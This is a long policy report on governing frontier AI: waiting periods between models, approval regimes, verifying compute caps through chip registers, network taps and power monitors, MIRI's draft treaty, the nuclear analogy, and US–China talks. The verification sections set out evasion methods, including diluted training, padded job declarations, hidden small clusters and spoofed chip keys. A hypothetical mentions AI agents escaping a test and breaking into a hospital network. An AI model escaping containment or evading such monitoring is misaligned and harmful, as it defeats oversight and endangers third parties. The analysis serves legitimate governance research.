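rounds a year. If d is 120, a wait of 90 days reduces the number from about 3 to 1.7. If automation cuts d to 10 days, the developer could complete about 36 rounds without a wait, but fewer than 4 with one. The rule therefore matters little while people do most of the work and a great deal once machines do.

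The waiting period does not limit how much each round achieves. If one round brought as much progress as a year of human research, four rounds in a year would still bring four years of progress. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, raised a similar concern. He called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait considerably, so whether the plan addresses Yoon's concern depends on whether the agency would do so while rivals catch up. A developer could also try to avoid the rule by advancing in many small steps, none of which made a model "significantly" more capable, so the agency would need to assess their combined effect.

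### Can anyone approve a model safely?

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, think that approving models one by one is bound to fail. Scientists and regulators do not know how to reliably predict what a model might do later, so a regulator could not tell which models to block. Westover and Sheffield fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

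Free-market critics accept much of this premise but draw the opposite conclusion. An article published by AEI, an American think tank, argues that if developers cannot predict their own models' failures, a government programme cannot certify a model as safe. It adds that established companies can afford approval more easily than newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a similar complaint about Amodei's plan from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He says that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. The Fable 5 case partly supports him.

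The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024), who studied the drug deadlines described earlier, had already listed reasons why drug-style approval might work poorly for frontier AI. A drug is a fixed substance, but developers keep changing their models, which makes the "product" hard to define. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms, the harms may spread from one system to others, and many developers might one day build such models unobserved.

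These objections are strong against any rule that requires a regulator to declare a model safe, but weaker against the waiting period, which would apply automatically to any sufficiently capable model, even a harmless one. Requiring approval would also reduce the danger even if tests caught only half of the dangerous models, provided companies did not become more reckless after passing. Westover and Sheffield's argument depends on companies becoming more reckless, which is plausible because a company with a certificate will find it easier to reassure investors, customers and staff.

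Under a broader limit on capability, governments would not have to decide whether each model is dangerous. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a country. The paper gives reasons for starting with American regulation before an international agreement. Inspectors would still need a test for that level of capability, and Westover and Sheffield's doubts about tests would apply to it too, though measuring what a model can do now is easier than predicting what it will do later.

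Zvi supports the five principles but doubts that they can be enforced effectively. He asks who would decide whether a risk assessment was good enough, and does not see how to write a requirement that an unwilling company could not satisfy only on paper. California's experience with Anthropic's two frameworks suggests that a willing company can also satisfy a requirement only on paper.

### Does Anthropic want the law it describes?

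Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, liked Amodei's essay but did not believe Anthropic would act on it. He said the company had used its influence to support only one federal bill, the October draft, and that the draft did none of the sensible things in the essay. In his view, Anthropic lobbies like a company that wants to race towards recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible.

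The documents support part of his criticism. The October draft leaves out automated AI research, one of the four dangers in Anthropic's June framework, so a court could not suspend a model merely for speeding up the development of its successors, the danger Amodei's speed limit addresses. The June framework would have let an agency block a model, but the October draft would require the agency to ask a judge. The draft would also override some state laws, whereas Amodei wrote in November that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

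Other explanations are less cynical. Anthropic had just seen what an agency could do to it without a judge, so it had reason to want a judge involved. It supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which counts against the claim that it opposes all state regulation, though none of those laws could be used to stop a model. It may also have changed its mind between October and November. Bullock mentions a view inside Anthropic that the October bill was a mistake, but he does not find that plausible.

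Amodei has promised to make passing as much of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock proposed that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it. The company's restraint, such as its delay of pretraining, cannot show whether it would support such a bill, because a company can slow itself down and still resist a law that would let someone else slow it down.

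### What the midterm elections change

From January, Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January unless it passes them first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

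An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If every Democrat supported it, four Republicans would be enough, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them. Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action, and four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI down. But overriding a veto from President Trump takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Democrats would need all of their own members, plus at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House.

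Wiblin, who wants AI development to slow down, suggests several ways for Congress to act. It could pass measures that both parties like, such as requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft or protecting employees who report dangers. It could add funding for the government's AI testing centre to the annual defence bill, which a president would find hard to veto. Senators could also block nominees for posts that affect AI.

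Hearings may change the most in the short run. Committees can make company staff answer under oath, and Wiblin would ask them which models they are training, how much compute they are using and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety tests. The answers would give the government some of the information that an inspector would collect, without a new law or the president's consent. But a committee could not stop a model based on what it heard.

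Wiblin wants California to act until Congress can agree on more. Governor Gavin Newsom had set a deadline of 16 November for a study of a "kill switch" for frontier AI, according to coverage that Rijo cites. No American AI law, including SB 53, now gives a state the power to switch off a model. The October draft could also remove some of the state rules that such a power would depend on.

Wiblin guesses that only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce a majority large enough to override him. He wants people to draft the legislation beforehand, because after such an incident lawmakers would be acting in a hurry, under pressure from an angry public, and many would know little about AI.

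## Could inspectors verify a limit on AI development?

Even a carefully drafted law needs something inspectors can measure. They can't measure a model's perplexity from outside the company, and a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until someone tests for it. Most plans for verifying a limit therefore start with the chips used to train models.

Developers need chips, data and algorithms. Chips are the easiest of the three to control, as Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report. Somebody has to manufacture, deliver, power and cool chips, whereas an employee can copy data and algorithms without anything going missing.

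Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms produce the fast memory that sits beside them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories make the key component of nearly all AI chips, but says this is hard to check. China is building its own supply chain, so the number may grow.

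### How many chips a cap allows

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the figure at which California's disclosure law begins to apply. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a developer might get 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip does

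4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹

operations. A run that reaches the cap in 100 days therefore needs

10²⁶ / (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips

That many chips cost hundreds of millions of dollars and draw about as much power as a town, but a developer evading the limit could use half as many for twice as long.

The number of chips needed also falls over time. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has historically dropped by a factor of about three each year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If that continues, the model that took 29,000 chips when governments signed the treaty will take about 3,200 two years later.

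| Years after signing | Operations for the same ability | H100s for a 100-day run | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 10 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1 MW |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 | 0.1 MW |

A cap left at 10²⁶ operations would therefore loosen quickly. After two years, it would allow a model as capable as one that once took 9 × 10²⁶ operations. If governments lower the cap to hold the ability of permitted models constant, inspectors will have to find clusters a ninth of the size. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

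### Finding chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing forbidden work on monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the cap comes down.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. With 1,000 chips, the coolers resemble those of a hospital or supermarket. With 100, everything fits into a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Based on the figures in the table, a forbidden training run could need less than 10 MW after about a year.

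That line rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the study assumed that nobody was trying to avoid detection. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though hiding that many would be difficult.

Many AI chips could be hidden from inspectors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for about 35 simultaneous runs at the cap. Most of the unknown owners are probably not hiding anything, but an inspector could not tell which ones were.

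### Five ways to check

Some methods are ready to use, but these reveal little about what the chips are computing.

| Method | What it detects | How to evade it | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips missing from declared sites | Never declare them | Number and location of chips | Available, though secure remote checks need research |
| Data-centre inspection | Extra chips or wiring at a known site | Use another site, or misuse permitted chips | Layout and equipment | Available |
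| Network monitoring | Traffic typical of training | Exchange less data between chips | Models and user data, if inspectors can read the traffic | Simple limits nearly ready; full analysis needs research |
| Re-running samples of declared work | False records of what chips did | Declare wasteful work and use the spare capacity | Code, data and models | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
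| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | Use a small, loyal or frightened team | Whatever the employee knows | Available |

Under a chip register, owners report each chip's serial number and location, and inspectors visit to count the chips. They can leave cameras behind, as the IAEA does in nuclear plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also discusses chips that report their own location. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 km away, because nothing travels faster than light. But the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, so an owner who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place.

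Inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a forbidden model or answering a customer's question. Network monitoring can help, because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its parameters, while chips that answer questions mainly send text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into small groups of chips and allow only slow connections between the groups.

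If each group has to share an update to a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one update takes about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit a second, even though that connection could carry millions of words a second. If training takes 10,000 steps and the groups share an update after every step, communication alone takes five years. But if developers find a way to share updates only once every 100 steps, it takes less than three weeks. Scher lists better distributed training as an open question for this method.

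A stronger version would intercept the traffic and compare it with the work the owner declared. The inspectors' equipment would then handle valuable secrets, so both sides would have to trust it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, rather than each chip, to avoid that requirement.

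Inspectors could re-run declared work, much as nuclear inspectors audit plutonium. The owner keeps a record of every job, and the chip-hours in the records have to add up to the number available. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. To hide a run at the cap, which takes about 69 million, the owner would have to disguise about 8% of them. If 8% of the records were false, inspectors who repeated 36 random jobs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. Two years later, with more efficient methods, the owner would need to hide less than 1%.

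An owner could also declare real jobs that include unnecessary calculations, then skip those calculations when nobody is checking and use the time for training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting this as an unsolved problem. Checking can be difficult even when the owner is honest, because repeating a job can give slightly different results. Inspectors would also need the owner's code, data and model to re-run a job. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where computers would do the checking and give inspectors the result without revealing the code, data or model.

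Whistleblowers can reveal secret work that instruments would miss, as a defector did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. If each of 200 people on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. A developer that automates most of its research would need fewer people, so whistleblowers could become less useful just as recursive self-improvement begins.

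### The 2026 tests

Inspectors could also check what a chip is doing by measuring how much electricity it uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson's software learned the pattern of permitted work, which in this test meant answering queries or sitting idle. It raised an alarm at any other pattern, so it didn't need examples of forbidden training.

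Kimpson then hid bursts of training among the permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that counted towards the result, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

In two other tests in 2026, researchers used examples to teach software to recognise AI training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy and Rahman and Tajdari 98%. But when an operator diluted a light form of training with other work, detection fell to 48–88% in the first study and 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98% with an additional check. Detectors in computer security often fail in the same way, when someone finds a disguise that their designers did not expect.

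Kimpson's approach avoids this problem but depends on honest recordings of permitted work, which set the alarm's sensitivity. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor missed all of one kind of hidden training. It still detected ordinary training, so inspectors who tested it with ordinary training would have thought it was working.

The experiment also used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. The same monitor on 29,000 chips would raise about 3,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these by responding only when many chips raise alarms at once, since a large training run needs thousands of chips, but nobody knows how well that would work against an operator who adapts. No government appears to have tried such a monitor in another country's data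 centre.

### How soon inspectors could be ready

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself. If each layer had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, all six would miss one violation in 64.

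However, the three technical layers are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until much more research is done. With only the other three layers, one violation in eight would escape detection, on the same assumption. Those three are also not fully independent of each other, because a government that frightens its scientists into silence can defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

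Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules for data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They make pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training that developers can spread over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of research, but that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access. For example, governments could let foreign inspectors live at a data centre, although they might then worry more about spying.

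These three studies are not fully independent, because Scher helped write the Oxford report and Miles Brundage worked on both that one and Baker's. If nobody limits training during the five years of preparation in their timetable, the run that needs 29,000 chips today will need about 120 by the time the inspectors are ready. Governments that want the option of a limit would therefore have to start building the equipment before they agree on one.

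### The strictest design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has drafted an agreement that would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a compute threshold for a ban. MIRI's threshold was the lowest, at a tenth of the one Al Ramiah and colleagues suggested and a thousandth of each of the other two.

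The draft by Scher and colleagues contains these main rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further.
- For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval, and developers may use only methods from an approved list.
- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility.
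- Governments have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Inspectors then track new chips from the factory onwards, and a factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.
- Governments must control or prohibit research that would make general AI much more capable, make its training much cheaper or produce better AI chips.

Many existing models already exceed the first limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 of them in mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but not train them much further.

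A low cap protects better against dangerous models than a high one, but it makes cheating harder to detect. At the rate used earlier, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, then in less than three years someone could do the equivalent of that run on 16 undeclared chips.

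This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop the cap from becoming useless. They hope inspectors could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve. But in a talk on an earlier draft, Scher named the research ban as one of the plan's weak points. A few researchers can develop an idea on paper, and inspectors might not hear of it until someone uses it.

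If a country broke the agreement, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt its AI development by other means, and in his talk Scher discussed destroying infrastructure. Gathering the chips in known places would make them easier to disable. The draft also creates a council, initially of the United States and China, that must approve inspections of suspicious sites. The council decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself.

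The drafters also acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, so their thresholds are guesses. They concede that a secret state project might escape detection and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They believe the agreement would have worked if countries had adopted it in late 2025, but they saw no political will for it.

Their confidence also depended on what models could do in August 2025. The draft mainly restricts training and lets existing models keep running, because these did not seem able to help much in building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that once models can substantially automate AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people use them, which would require more intrusive monitoring. If Pachocki's forecast for 2027 is right, inspectors might soon need to read what a model is working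 on as well as check that nobody is training it.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

MIRI borrowed many of its rules from nuclear treaties. Others have also looked for lessons about AI in the history of nuclear technology, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so.

The strongest part of the comparison is control of a scarce ingredient. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model requires many chips. Both ingredients are hard to make without equipment that few suppliers sell, and producing or using them at scale takes large sites and a lot of power. In one of the works Hatz reviewed, Mauricio Baker argues that AI verification could be about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared in advance.

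Inspectors can learn less from a chip than from a sample of uranium. They can measure how far the uranium has been enriched, and traces of it can remain in a building for years. A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as any other. Chips also aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors cannot find them in a lorry or a warehouse.

Trained models are also harder to track than plutonium. An audit can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the owner has 8 kg less, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Once its developer publishes it or a thief shares it, inspectors who control every large data centre can prevent further large-scale training, but they can't stop people from using the copies.

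Inspectors would also have far more sites to visit than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres drawing more than 0.1 MW. Many have no AI chips, but inspectors would have to find out which do. Private companies own most of the chips and use them for ordinary business, so shutting down a suspicious site could disrupt a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

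The most serious difference from nuclear inspection is that the amount of computing needed for a dangerous AI model keeps shrinking. The IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its significant quantity for decades, because the physics of a bomb does not change. If that figure fell as fast as the computing needed for a given AI model, it would be 0.9 kg after two years and about 100 grams after four. Inspectors would have to keep replacing their instruments and sampling plans, and an amount of plutonium that was harmless at one inspection would be enough for a bomb by a later one.

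Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which policies not to copy. It can also warn of political obstacles. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. A cap on AI that let the current leaders keep their best models while preventing others from catching up could meet the same objection, even if inspectors could verify it.

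Scher mentions that a superintelligence nobody can control would threaten even the country that built it, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over an enemy. This difference might make a limit on AI easier to keep, but it would reduce the temptation to cheat only for governments that believe the threat is real.

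## Would the United States and China enforce a shared limit?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agree in general terms that people should stay in control of AI. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). American and Chinese institutions build most of the world's notable models. A limit that both governments enforced at home would therefore restrain nearly every leading developer, but neither government has publicly proposed one.

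### What each government wants

Trump sent mixed signals that week. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence (SI), his administration's name for AI. But *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he then told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" with China and added that "whoever wins SI wins".

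These statements are compatible if Trump objects to expensive rules and to rules made by international bodies, but would accept light rules that he and Xi agree on. A cap that stopped American developers from training their next models would be strict and expensive.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, says the United States must stay ahead. He argues that strong American models are the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese ones. On this view, a limit that reduced the American lead would be dangerous.

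China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. China gives up little by taking this position, because it has a veto in the Security Council. In 2025 it also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with headquarters in Shanghai.

China is suspicious of American limits on computing. On 1 December its commerce ministry accused the United States of restricting access to overseas computing power "in an attempt to suppress China's artificial intelligence development", according to the Global Times article *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Chinese officials would probably ask whether a proposed compute cap was really another export control.

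Since 2023 China has required many providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release, though these checks deal largely with political content. The Fable 5 order showed that the American government can also restrict a model overnight. Both governments could therefore stop at least some of their own companies if they wanted to.

### Talks without published rules

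Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start government talks on AI. Bessent said then that they would work on a protocol, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

China's commerce ministry says the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (see also Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It described the November meeting as the inaugural one, so the two governments count the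 rounds differently.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the meeting. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting took place or published any results from it. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

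An incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The two countries also have a poor record with hotlines. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

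The Shenzhen meeting came closer to setting a limit. Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. If one approval were enough, an officer could authorise a week of attacks and software could carry them out without further approval.

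According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the agreement. Xi and President Biden made a similar promise in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons, also without an inspection procedure.

In a Caixin opinion article of 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could use its existing powers to enforce such duties on its own companies. They would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

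### Can either country afford to stop?

The pessimistic argument begins with Trump's belief that whoever wins AI wins everything. In the repeated game described earlier, the threat of later retaliation cannot deter a party that expects a breach to bring lasting victory. Each government also has reason to fear that the other is secretly continuing development. A cap would take away the United States' chance to extend its lead, and it would hold China in second place.

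How dangerous a secret breach would be depends partly on the size of the lead. Suppose both countries stop, with the leader L months ahead, and the follower then carries on secretly at a fraction f of the normal pace. It catches up after L / f months. If the leader needs d months to discover the breach and r months to restart its own training, it will still be ahead when it restarts, provided that

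d + r < L / f

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. If the United States paused and China secretly continued at half the normal pace, China would need 14 months to close such a gap. If the United States took six months to notice and two to restart, it would keep some of its lead. If its lead were three months and China worked at full speed, China would overtake it long before it restarted. If AI models came to do most of the research and tripled the pace, a seven-month lead would last about ten weeks.

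China is behind the United States in AI development, so if the United States cheated, the gap would widen from the first day. China would therefore need to detect a breach sooner than the United States would.

American officials who describe their country's lead over China have an interest in how large it looks. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind", but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* shows he was speaking about chips. A country with worse chips can still build good models by using more chips or training more efficiently.

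People also disagree about how quickly anyone would notice a breach. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects frontier training to be easy to see. He calculates that the largest run possible in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Koopmanschap and Barten worry more about hidden sites with a few thousand chips. Both could be right, because Belfield describes the largest future runs, while a violator might only need to match what the largest runs achieved a few years earlier. A limit is therefore easier to verify if only frontier systems are dangerous.

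The optimistic argument builds on Scher's point that an uncontrollable AI would threaten even the country that built it. Take the earlier payoffs of 3 points for keeping to the limit and 5 for breaking it alone, and suppose that a violator has a chance c of losing control of its AI, which costs it 20 points. A breach is then worth

5 × (1 − c) − 20 × c = 5 − 25c

This falls below 3 once c exceeds 8%. Above that figure, a government that expects its rival to comply would also comply, even without the threat of punishment. It would still have to be confident that its rival saw the danger the same way.

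Trump has shown little sign of rating the risk that high. In Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". But Bessent has said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents, so the Trump administration at least recognises the danger.

The fear that both governments most clearly share is that criminals and terrorists will obtain powerful models. That gives them a reason to keep these models from others, but not to stop building them. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in much the same way on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, while enlarging their own arsenals.

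The United States and China have never signed a treaty limiting their own nuclear arsenals, although supporters of an agreement often cite the later Soviet–American treaties. China has refused to join talks on such limits, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. It could make the same objection to a cap on AI.

Nuclear testing is a better precedent. In 1996 both countries signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so China accepted a limit that kept it at a disadvantage. Neither country ratified the treaty, which has never entered into force. Yet over the next 29 years international monitors did not confirm a nuclear explosion by either country. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly conducting a small test in 2020, which China denied.

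The test ban shows that these two governments can respect the same limit for decades without a court or sanctions to enforce it. But seismometers in other countries can detect all but the smallest explosions, and the United States and China could maintain their existing weapons without testing them. A cap on AI would be harder to monitor, and both governments would give up more by keeping to it.

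### What states would sign in 2026

More than 80 countries attended a summit in Spain on military AI in February 2026, but only 35 endorsed its principles, which were not legally binding. Neither the United States nor China endorsed them. Both had endorsed a vaguer text at the first of these summits, in 2023, and the United States had endorsed a more detailed one in 2024.

This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that governments readily accept commitments that require little of them. The change of US president could also explain the American refusal, but not China's.

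In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the November conference in Geneva left a group of government experts to recommend whether a possible accord should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, diplomats told InfoCom.

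China was less prominent among the opponents. It has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. But it defines such weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover few of them. In late November, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement favouring international governance of military AI, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad, but the statement did not commit China to give up any weapon.

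Some observers want willing countries to get around the consensus rule by writing a treaty outside the Geneva forum. Governments agreed to a strong ban on anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, but the United States, China and Russia never joined it. In 2025 five European members began to withdraw because they feared Russia, which was free to keep using mines. Willing countries could ban a dangerous kind of AI this way too, but the United States and China, the two countries most able to build it, could stay out.

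### Who could compel a great power?

In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an international body to collect incident reports and set containment standards, which are rules for keeping AI systems inside their test environments. Such a body could help governments learn from one another's accidents, and it might embarrass a developer whose agents had escaped. But setting standards and receiving reports would not give it the power to stop an American or Chinese company.

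Other countries can sometimes penalize companies that ignore a standard, for example by refusing landing rights to unsafe airlines. They could likewise refuse to buy AI models from developers that do not meet the AI standard. But this would only reduce a developer's sales, and a containment failure can happen in its laboratory long before it has a product to sell.

Belfield offers a more ambitious plan, with four institutions that could grow out of existing ones over years or decades.

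| Institution | What it would do | Outside pressure on the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation based on training compute | Require notice of large runs, then risk assessments and possibly approval | None |
| International AI Agency | Harmonise national rules and monitor whether countries apply them | Only what both agree to accept |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Deny advanced chips to countries without certified rules | Some on China, very little on the United States |
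| Partnership between the United States, its allies and companies | Carry out frontier training in shared, secure facilities | Allies could withdraw from an American project |

The plan relies on controlling access to chips. A company that refused oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier training run, and a country without certified rules could not import them. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He accepts that the plan becomes less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites make large concentrations of chips less important.

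The threat to withhold chips would work best against countries that are not leading the race. It is much weaker against China, because the United States already withholds its best chips. Washington could offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections, but that would help its main rival compete. China is also developing its own chips and has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy, according to Bessent.

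Other countries would find it even harder to enforce a limit on the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply equipment, processors and memory that American developers need, so together they could in theory halt much of the industry, but all three rely on American military support. The Dutch foreign minister rejects an American bill that would tighten limits on exports of chip-making equipment to China, but imposing a rule on Americans would be much harder than refusing to follow an American one.

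Belfield started from national rules, which have weakened since he wrote. In 2024 a presidential order required American developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, so an international agency could no longer harmonise that rule with other countries' rules. The agency could report breaches to the Security Council, but the United States and China both have vetoes there.

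Poorer countries may object as well. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate a UN agreement on digital cooperation, told Goldberg, a podcast host, that some developing countries had suspected that "safety" was a way to deny them the technology, which is how they saw the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She now sees growing agreement that governments need to discuss AI safety. A chip agreement run by the countries that already have the best models could revive the suspicion.

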